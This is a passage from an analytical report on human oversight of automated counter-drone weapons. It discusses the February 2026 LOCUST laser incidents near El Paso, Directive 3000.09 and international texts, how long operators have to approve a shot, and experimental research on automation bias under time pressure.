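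Policy debates use the simpler terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" for the human's role. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with weapons that act alone while an operator supervises. Its example is the Altius, an attack drone from Anduril, which also makes Lattice. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each target. Evidently the same weapon can be set to require an operator's consent or only to allow a veto, so knowing which product a base has bought may not reveal which method its operators use.

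### Two laser shots near El Paso

Two incidents near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026 show how a single wrong judgment can cause a shot to fail. Both involved LOCUST, a laser weapon made by AeroVironment.

Early in the month, staff of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, fired a LOCUST laser on loan from the Army at what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense* (Altman, 2026) notes that multiple reports identified the object as a Mylar balloon, although the White House insisted it was a cartel drone. Reports also differ on whether the laser hit anything. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still assessing the laser's risk to other aircraft and had warned the Pentagon that it would close the airspace if it did not get enough time and information. The dispute led to the closure of the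 airspace over El Paso.

On 25 February the military used a LOCUST to shoot down a small CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the south-east. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Defense Department, CBP and the FAA called the target "seemingly threatening". They said the shot took place far from populated areas, with no commercial aircraft nearby. Three Democratic members of Congress blamed poor coordination between the agencies.

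People authorised both shots. No public account shows whether the software recommended anything in either case, or what it recommended. The crews may have accepted a wrong label from the software or applied the wrong label themselves.

The judgment that the target was hostile was wrong at Fort Hancock and, if the reports of a balloon are right, in the earlier shot too. In the earlier shot, the CBP crew may have been able to see the balloon on camera, since aiming a laser normally means keeping a camera on the target. At Fort Hancock, even a perfect picture would have shown a real drone. The crew needed to know who owned it, which they could have learned only from CBP or from a shared record of friendly flights. If nobody had told them, they might have weighed everything on the console and deliberately approved a mistaken shot.

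According to Altman, rules the Pentagon adopted in December 2025 had already allowed it to share drone tracks and sensor data with the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department. The rules also removed the "fence-line" limit on how far from an installation its commander may act against drones. A larger defended area brings more of other people's drones within reach, which makes sharing this data more necessary.

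Need is partly a legal question, and Congress had decided some of it before either crew saw a target. A lawyer for the drone industry's trade association told Altman that one statute lets the military act against drones to protect its installations and missions, but gives it no general power to police the airspace. Another gives Homeland Security and the Justice Department limited authority to protect certain facilities. Altman said the limits on the military were a large part of why CBP was involved at El Paso.

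Neither account blames the misidentification on the choice of a laser over another effector, but if the crew at Fort Hancock had jammed the drone instead, it might have landed intact. The FAA objected to the laser as a type of weapon rather than to its selection for one target. Jason Mayes, a test official at US Northern Command, had raised similar questions in October 2024, asking how far the beam travels beyond its target and whether it could affect passing aircraft, satellites or "hikers up on a hill". An operator cannot work that out during an engagement. Engineers have to measure the danger beforehand, and the operator then needs to see what lies behind the particular drone.

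The agencies' assurances that no town or airliner was nearby at Fort Hancock concern the choice of weapon and when to use it. They give no reason to think that the crew carefully judged whether the target was hostile.

Neither the military nor CBP appears to have published an investigation of the February shots. Later news concerns other engagements. *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down ‘Cartel-Linked’ Drones* (Llanos, 2026) reported that Northern Command announced in August 2026 what it called the first high-energy laser strike on cartel-linked drones. That description is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim about February, unless the command was counting only the military's own shots. In September officials credited the laser with shooting down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News (2026), but that count leaves out anything the crews considered and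 refused.

### What the American rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation.

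The glossary is more precise, defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting targets. Of the four judgments, the definition clearly reserves only the judgment of need for a person, since selecting a target means deciding to engage it. The software may suggest whether a target is hostile and may decide the timing itself, and the definition does not address who chooses between a gun and a jammer.

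Operators have a wider duty to use weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. An operator who approves a gun that will fire across a crowded road could breach that duty. The duty applies to the choice of weapon only indirectly, and only if the operator knows, or should know, where the rounds will go.

Under the glossary, a "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or type. One press to approve a batch of six drones arriving together could therefore qualify as selecting a group. An order to shoot any quadcopter that appears overnight would not, and a weapon acting on it would count as autonomous. Just Security raises the problem of an attack on a tank formation that scatters after the operator has selected it. Drone swarms pose the same problem because they can split up, and an unrelated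 drone can fly into one.

None of this requires a base to use consent. The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Drones with nobody on board count as equipment. The supervisor must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, so approval by veto can qualify. A jammer may be exempt even without a supervisor, because the directive also exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review.

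The 2023 directive is looser than the department policy Colonel Pelini described in 2021, under which a human had to authorise the engagement. The directive does not require this for every shot. If American bases still do, the requirement comes from other orders or their own procedures. Even under the policy Pelini described, the human has to decide only whether an engagement is needed, and may rely on the screen for the drone's identity, the choice of weapon and the timing.

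The directive also binds only the Defense Department, and CBP belongs to Homeland Security. The Army had to follow the directive when it developed and fielded its laser, but on its face the text did not govern the CBP staff who fired at the supposed cartel drone. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which might include command software that only advises. Just Security finds it unclear where software that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall, and calls on the Pentagon to clarify this.

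On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to American policy.

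### Automation bias in international texts

The directive does not mention *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. The rules that come closest to addressing it require a console's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and make clear how to switch functions on and off. A console could meet these requirements and still show a bird as a hostile drone, with a large green button beside it.

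Two international texts do mention the problem. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. In principle the declaration covers all four judgments, since an operator can rely too much on software for any of them. But it is not legally binding, and each state decides what the training contains and whether it has worked.

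The other text, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), is a working draft kept by a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The December 2025 version calls for measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also says that people and states remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. An operator who accepts three judgments from the software therefore remains responsible for them.

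The draft may not cover most counter-drone consoles, however. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the draft proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A weapon that requires an operator's consent involves human intervention, at least in selecting the target. Read literally, the passage on automation bias would cover a system that an operator can only veto but not one where the operator must approve each engagement, even though automation bias can affect each approval.

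| Rule | Force | Which of the four judgments it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons | Policy that binds the US military | The operator decides need. Software may propose hostility and settle timing, and the definition is silent on the effector |
| Directive 3000.09, operator-supervised weapons | The same | Software may make all four, while the operator can stop the engagement |
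| Pelini's account of US policy | An official's description from 2021 | A human decides need |
| Political Declaration | Not legally binding | All four in principle, through training |
| UN working draft | Not in force | All four in principle, but perhaps only for weapons that act without human intervention |

The draft's wording continued to change during 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version from June. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control, and wanted the separate passage on bias in data to use the term "algorithmic bias" to make the problem clear. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing bias and to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control".

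The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the draft. They agreed to continue talks for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but decisions need consensus, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that the agreement doesn't settle whether any future measures will be legally binding.

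## How much time there is to decide

The *decision window* is the number of seconds from when a recommendation appears to the last moment when approving it can still work. It is much shorter than the drone's flight to the base, because the sensors and software use up the first part of that flight and the effector needs the last part to reach the drone.

### Calculating a window

In this illustrative example, a drone flies straight at a base at 40 metres a second, and the radar detects it 3 kilometres away. Tracking, classification and a camera check take 28 seconds, so the drone is 1,880 metres away when the recommendation appears. The software recommends an interceptor that needs 4 seconds to launch and flies at 80 metres a second. It must hit the drone at least 500 metres from the base.

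The drone reaches the 500-metre line 62.5 seconds after detection. The interceptor needs 4 seconds to launch and 6.25 seconds to fly there, so the last useful approval comes about 52 seconds after detection. The recommendation appeared at 28 seconds, which leaves a window of about 24 seconds. In general, the window *W* is:

$$W = \frac{R-d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - L - T$$

Here *R* is the detection range, *d* is the closest acceptable distance for the hit, *v* and *u* are the speeds of the drone and the interceptor, *L* is the launch time and *T* is the time the software takes to produce the recommendation. If six such drones arrive together and one operator must approve each engagement separately, the operator has 4 seconds for each.

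Real drone speeds and radar detection ranges vary widely. The top speed in JIATF-401's handbook is 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second, which is half the speed in the example. Racing quadcopters can reach 40 metres a second, and the usual figure for the Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone, is about 185 kilometres an hour, or roughly 50 metres a second. Makers of short-range radars commonly advertise detection ranges of one to a few kilometres against a small quadcopter, and hills, buildings and birds can reduce them. In the next table, only the drone's speed and the detection range differ from the example.

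| Drone's speed | Detected at 1.5 km | Detected at 3 km | Detected at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (fast hobby quadcopter) | 12 s | 87 s | 187 s |
| 40 m/s (the example) | No window | 24 s | 74 s |
| 50 m/s (roughly a Shahed) | No window | 12 s | 52 s |

"No window" means that the last useful moment for approval passes before the recommendation appears. Some of these windows are long enough for a phone call, so counter-drone decisions have no single speed. Faster software can also give people more time. Under the formula, each second saved in classification adds a second to the window, as long as the saving isn't used to justify a cheaper radar with a shorter range.

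*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on trials of systems from several makers. It estimates that in high-risk cases, such as a drone carrying explosives, operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond. The example allows 52 seconds for all of that, so its 24-second window may be generous. The paper attributes delays to slow sensor updates, poor handover from radar to camera, slow links between different makers' equipment, and rules. Airport staff, for instance, often have to coordinate with another authority before anyone can act against a drone, and if that call took 20 seconds, it would leave only 4 seconds of the example's window.

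### Each effector has its own deadline

The time an operator has to decide about the same drone differs by effector. The requirements below are again illustrative, and each decision window starts when the recommendation appears, 28 seconds after detection.

| Effector | What it needs | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer | 15 seconds for the drone to lose its link and stop, no closer than 500 m | 20 s |
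| Interceptor | 4 seconds to launch and 6 to fly, with a hit no closer than 500 m | 24 s |
| Laser | 2 seconds to aim and 5 on the same spot, finishing no closer than 300 m | 33 s |
| Gun | 2 seconds to aim and half a second of flight, with a hit no closer than 200 m | 40 s |

If an operator studies the camera picture for 22 seconds, it is too late to use the jammer. After 25 seconds it is also too late for the interceptor, and only the laser and the gun remain. Waiting makes the identification more reliable but can rule out the weapon that would do the least harm if the identification is wrong. The least harmful responses, such as following the drone home or asking a neighbouring agency whether it owns the drone, usually take the longest.

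This order does not always hold. A jammer that forced the drone to land at once would remain useful for longer, and a gun might never be usable if there were a busy road behind the target. An operator cannot work out these deadlines while also judging the target, and waiting for a better look can mean losing an option.

A recommendation can also expire while the operator is reading it. If the operator approves the interceptor three seconds late, it will meet the drone about 420 metres from the base instead of 500. That may not matter if the 500-metre limit includes a safety margin, but it matters a great deal if the wreckage would now fall on a barracks. If the software switches its recommendation from the interceptor to the gun during the delay, an operator who meant to approve the interceptor could approve the gun by mistake.

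### Why approvals pile up

Four seconds per drone is an average, and it assumes that the operator never pauses. An operator who needs 8 seconds for each approval could approve action against only three of the six drones in the 24-second window. The other three would still be awaiting approval when the interceptors could no longer stop them.

A queue forms when drones arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Suppose a new recommendation appears every 6 seconds, each with its own 24-second window, and the operator still takes 8 seconds over each. Every recommendation waits 2 seconds longer than the one before. The operator approves the ninth 24 seconds after it appeared, just in time, and the tenth after 26 seconds, which is too late. If the operator continues in order of arrival, every later approval is late too. Skipping expired recommendations would let the operator approve about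 three in four of the later ones in time.

Queues form even when the operator can keep up on average, because arrivals bunch together. For one person who takes a fixed time *s* over each approval, with recommendations arriving at random, the average wait before the operator starts on one is:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

The symbol *ρ* is the fraction of the time that the operator is busy. With 8 seconds per approval and one recommendation every 16 seconds on average, the operator is busy half the time and the average wait is 4 seconds. With one every 10 seconds, the operator is busy 80% of the time and the average wait rises to 16 seconds. The wait and the approval together then average 24 seconds, which is the whole window, so many recommendations will expire. With one every 9 seconds, the average wait is 32 seconds.

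An attacker who sends drones together can create a longer queue than random arrivals would. Birds, friendly drones and false alarms may also join the queue. Doroftei and colleagues noted that evaluators recommend testing systems with tens of simultaneous tracks. If 30 tracks each produced a recommendation, an operator who spent 8 seconds on each would need four minutes.

A base can add operators or keep minor tracks out of the queue. The easiest solution is for the operator to spend less time on each approval, which needs no new staff or software and can happen without anyone deciding to do it.

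### What people do with advice when time is short

Time pressure generally makes people follow automated advice more, and some evidence suggests that they also check it less. It is less certain that they accept more wrong advice. Relying more on a good system may be sensible under time pressure, because hurrying makes people's own judgment worse. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reported that hurried participants in a simulated drone search for targets depended more on an automated aid, and that this improved their results when the aid was highly reliable.

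The clearest increase in accepted errors under time pressure is in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). In its second experiment, 316 people recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. Some participants saw two timers, one of which set a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, participants with timers gave the AI's answer in 59% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 41% for participants without timers. Those with timers also worked faster, taking 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76.

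Their average accuracy score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74. Relying on the AI also gave hurried people many right answers, so a test of overall accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem.

Two newer experiments also found more reliance but no clear increase in accepted errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They judged whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds of viewing and in 14.8% after 10. Part of that difference is expected, because less accurate first answers disagree more often with an accurate system.

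When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% in the 2-second trials and by 31% in the 10-second trials. The effect of time was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its figure, reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Wrong AI estimates led specialists to abandon a correct judgment in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19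 without it, but with so few cases that difference is only suggestive.

The experiment most like choosing an effector is in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). An operator with a 24-second window may therefore not review a recommendation carefully if a queue or a phone call takes up half of that time.

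Few of these experiments measured checking directly. Rieger and Manzey measured it in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, using a simulated medical task in which people looked for target letters. According to Hua and colleagues, participants searched the images less when they were hurried and had an automated aid. In a luggage-screening experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, high time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more targets. Participants were also slightly less accurate with the automated aid than without it.

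The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit equally hurt the performance of people working alone and people who saw automated advice before inspecting the image. It did not hurt those who got the advice afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues found a similar pattern: time pressure raised overreliance less, from 36% to 44%, when people answered before seeing the advice. They also cite earlier experiments in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the advice less.

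One possible explanation for most of these results is that hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they had first, whether it was their own or the machine's. Command software normally supplies the first answer, because it displays a label such as "hostile quadcopter" and a recommended weapon before the operator has formed a view.

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, specialists with more years of experience relied less on the AI. Hua and colleagues found that when the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of the trials where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had felt sure. These results are a reason to worry about part-time console operators such as military police, although nobody in these experiments was doing that job.

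Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people, so a base would have to observe operators at work to find them. In an earlier experiment with 159 participants, people who had worked under a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. Operators who train only for mass attacks may similarly rush when they face one slow drone and have a minute and a half to decide.

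There is little military evidence at these speeds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave West Point cadets 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft, which is longer than the 4 seconds per drone in the worked example. Salatino and colleagues tested limits of 4 and 15 seconds with 36 Belgian cadets and officers who played drone pilots deciding whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' sense of responsibility fell from 73 to 71 under the shorter limit, and from 75 to 69 when an AI advised them. Both changes are small, and the only effect the researchers reported on decisions to attack was from the type of scenario, not from the time limit or the AI advice.

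### The five-second proposal

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. In its full report, ARI would let commanders waive the rule when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified, and would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

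ARI argues that Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for human judgment, so an operator can satisfy it by merely glancing at a recommendation. A legal minimum would make human review the normal case, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so. ARI accepts that operators also need training, a clear interface and commanders who expect them to question the software, but argues that none of these can help an operator who has no time to use them.

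People do need some minimum time to decide, but the evidence for five seconds is weak. ARI takes its lower bound from a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene when they take over from an automated car. It concludes that people cannot build a basic picture of the scene in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Understanding where the cars are is a different task from noticing that a machine has mislabelled a friendly drone, which may require looking at a second screen or calling someone.

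The upper bound fits less well. It comes from research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification worse. That finding is about outdated position data, so it does not show that giving a person ten seconds to think does any harm.

ARI also cites the 2003 incident in which an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI concedes that the case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the mistake. The case suggests that five seconds would not have been enough, and ARI writes in its full report that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. If that is right, a five-second minimum is too short to do what ARI wants. Hua and colleagues' results also suggest that five seconds is too short, since participants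 who saw the faces for 5 seconds changed their answers about as often as those who saw them for 2, and significantly more often than those who saw them for 10.

It is unclear whether the rule would cover counter-drone defence. The minimum would apply by default to lethal decisions about "people or platforms". The exemptions do not mention drones, but they include systems that stop rockets just before they hit a vehicle, systems that shoot down artillery and mortar rounds, and "other inbound intercepts". An attack drone diving at a base closely resembles an incoming shell, so shooting it down would probably be exempt. A quadcopter that hovers and films is more like a platform, but shooting it down might not count as lethal because nobody is on board. The rule is most needed when the software has labelled an aircraft with people in it as a drone, but the operator would not know that the rule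 applied.

The main objection is that a fixed delay can leave too little time to stop the drone. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 200 metres in five seconds. In the simulation by Palmas described earlier, the fastest drones could reach the effectors in little more than three seconds, so under a five-second rule operators could not have fired at them before they arrived. ARI recognises that an opponent without such a rule could act faster, but replies that military systems already operate with delays in their data links, and that Aegis and Patriot give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. However, it describes those periods as "low single-digit seconds", which may be less than the proposed minimum. A waiver helps only if a commander has granted it before the drone appears.

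In the worked example, the rule would add no delay for a single drone if the operator spent the five seconds reading the recommendation anyway. For six drones, the effect would depend on how Congress worded the rule. Under ARI's wording, the five seconds run from each recommendation, so all six periods would end at the same time, while the operator was still looking at the first drone. The rule would delay the weapons without ensuring that anyone had looked at the other five drones. If the law instead required five seconds of attention to each drone, the operator would finish four in 20 seconds and miss the deadline for the fifth by less than a second.

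Software that keeps revising its recommendation also complicates the operator's guaranteed five seconds to decide. If the recommendation changes every three seconds and each change restarts the clock, the weapon can never fire. If changes do not restart the clock, the software could replace a jammer with a gun after four seconds, leaving the operator one second to notice.

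## Automation bias: approving a wrong recommendation

Operators can approve a wrong recommendation even when they have time to check it. Suppose the software labels a police drone as hostile and recommends the gun, while the camera picture on the next monitor shows police markings. An operator who approves the shot makes a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt, such as ignoring an attack drone in plain view on the camera because the software had raised no alert. Both errors can result from automation bias.

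### What counts as automation bias

In 1998 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied airline pilots, defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) points out that the concept applies only if contradicting evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. This rules out many mistaken shots at drones, because the console does not always show signs of an error. The crew that shot down the border agency's drone at Fort Hancock, for example, may have had no way to learn whose it was.

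Jovchevski and colleagues also describe a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the software without looking at evidence they could easily have checked. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the software anyway. An operator with the weak form never looks at the camera picture of the police drone, while an operator with the strong form sees the markings and assumes that the software must be right. Moving the camera picture next to the label might help the first operator but would do little for the second.

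Some errors are not automation bias because nobody could have avoided them in the time allowed. Lavender, which the Israeli military used in the Gaza war, listed people as potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the wrongful deaths resulted from misuse of the system, not automation bias. By the same reasoning, an operator who has four seconds for each of six drones and approves one wrong shot is not necessarily biased, because the base has assigned more checking than one person can do.

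The same shot at the police drone could also have explanations other than automation bias.

| Explanation | What the operator did | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Approved without looking at the camera picture, or saw the markings and approved anyway | The operator gave the label more weight than the evidence |
| Complacency | Stopped watching the cameras an hour earlier, after a week without problems | The operator was watching too little before any recommendation appeared |
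| Justified trust | Checked everything on the console and found nothing against a label that is nearly always right | The evidence never reached the console |
| Obedience to a procedure | Followed a standing order to engage any track labelled hostile inside the fence | The order left no room for the operator's judgement |

The console's log might look identical in all four cases. Experimenters can distinguish them more easily because they decide what evidence is on the screen and can record whether the operator looked at it.

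### Why people accept wrong advice

One explanation for automation bias is that people save mental effort where they can. An operator can read the recommendation on the screen instead of comparing the camera picture, the radio receiver and the flight schedule. A rival explanation is that people trust the machine because they believe it is better at the task than they are.

Whether belief in computers or attention and effort matters more seems to depend on how hard a recommendation is to check. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Linda Skitka and her co-authors found in early experiments that people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow advice that the available information contradicted. In those experiments, all the information was easy to get. When people had to work harder to get it, their beliefs about computers mattered relatively little, and Skitka's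 team thought that attention and effort mattered more. An operator who has to open another window or telephone a neighbouring unit might therefore approve a wrong recommendation without having much faith in the software.

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey listed shared accountability among the influences on automation bias. An operator who knows that a manufacturer tested the classifier and a commander approved its use may feel less need to question the label. The review also found that the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. Counter-drone software recommends a specific action when it names a gun and a target.

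Workload draws attention elsewhere. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated cockpit tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance dropped below a threshold. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. The average rating was 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not.

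The aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. They used it about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, although the experiment could have missed a difference because it had so few people and such short trials. Using automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

These results apply only partly to drone defence. Ranes and colleagues measured whether people switched automation on, which is a different decision from accepting a specific wrong recommendation. Following a prompt may also have been sensible, since the prompts appeared when the aviators were already doing badly. The study is more useful as a warning about screening operators by questionnaire, because even experienced military aviators' stated trust was a poor predictor of their behaviour.

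Taking other duties away from operators would not remove automation bias either. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found it in people who had only one task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports the best-known early experiment, which used a flight simulator to test how pilots dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of those with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

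A quarter of the pilots in the comparison group made the mistake without any automated advice, so the automation accounts for only 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate. The task resembles approving a shot because the advice named one drastic action and the person who had to act could see the evidence against it. But pilots are trained thoroughly on engine instruments, while a military police officer at a counter-drone console may know much less about what a radar track of a bird looks like.

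Experience may not protect operators. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision aid gave them wrong advice, and the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it. But more experienced pilots made more omission errors in the 1998 study.

### Recommending which unit should attack which target

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes two experiments that come closer to the choice of a weapon. In the earlier one, from 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had people identify and engage targets in an air-defence task with imperfect automated help. Some received only information about a target's status, while others received a recommendation about its identity. Wrong help harmed performance more when it came as a recommendation.

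In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman published a more realistic version, which is the closest of these experiments to choosing an effector. Participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. The aid took one of four forms:

- a list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, but no ranking
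- a list of all the pairings in order of priority
- the best three pairings
- the single best pairing

The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When it was right, all the forms improved accuracy, more so as they narrowed the choice, and most when the aid named only the best pairing. Participants also decided faster with a reliable recommendation. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms that ranked the pairings, but not with the unranked list.

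The most surprising result is that a wrong pairing at the top of the full ranked list misled participants even though they could see every alternative. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people with an unranked list keep working out the value of each option for themselves, while people with a ranking may stop doing so. If the same happens at a counter-drone console, showing the second-best and third-best effectors beneath the recommendation would not by itself make operators compare them.

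The experiment tested only some of what an operator approves. The map already identified the enemy units, so participants did not have to decide whether a target was hostile. The results are therefore good evidence about accepting the wrong weapon or priority, but they provide little evidence about accepting a false "hostile" label. The experiment also used ground units on a map, whereas an operator watching a drone approach has a moving target, a camera picture and a deadline that depends on the weapon. Any of these could make errors easier or harder to notice.

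### Why a more accurate aid's errors are harder to catch

Rovira and her colleagues found that wrong recommendations harmed decisions more when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. People see fewer errors from a more reliable aid, so they have less reason to look for them.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen even to a sensible operator. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *H* the harm from acting on it. Let *C* be the cost of checking, including the risk that the drone gets through in the meantime. Checking is worth it on average if:

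$$p \times q \times H > C$$

Suppose that *q* is 0.8, *H* is 100 and *C* is 2. If one recommendation in five is wrong, the left side is 16 and checking is clearly worthwhile. If one in 50 is wrong, the left side is 1.6, and the operator does better on average by approving without a check, although each wrong recommendation is just as dangerous. If *H* were 200 at that error rate, because the track might be an aircraft with people in it, checking would again be worthwhile. An operator who is used to approving everything may not notice when the potential harm has changed.

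More accurate software also gives operators less practice at finding mistakes. An operator who sees 20 recommendations a week from software that is right 99% of the time will see a wrong one about every five weeks. After a mistaken shot, the wreckage may be too damaged for anyone to discover the error and tell the operator.

Even if operators catch a smaller share of a more accurate aid's errors, that is not a reason to prefer less accurate software. Out of 100 recommendations, an aid with 60% reliability gives 40 wrong ones, and an aid with 80% reliability gives 20. If operators accepted half of the wrong recommendations from the first aid and three quarters from the second, they would act on 20 errors with the first and 15 with the second. A designer who assumed that operators would still catch half of the second aid's errors would expect them to act on only 10.

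The figures in that example are invented, but later work found a similar pattern. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which an automated adviser helped participants choose uninhabited vehicles for missions. Seeing more of the adviser's reasoning helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew the adviser's reliability was low. Even with the added reasoning, they still accepted more wrong advice when its reliability was high, perhaps because they did not read the reasoning closely enough.

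It is uncertain how well these results apply to very accurate software, because the best tool in the Air Force's experiments was far more reliable than either version of the aid that Rovira and her colleagues tested. The same tendency would probably continue at that level of reliability, but their experiment provides no estimate of how many of the software's remaining errors people would catch.

### When consent is not informed

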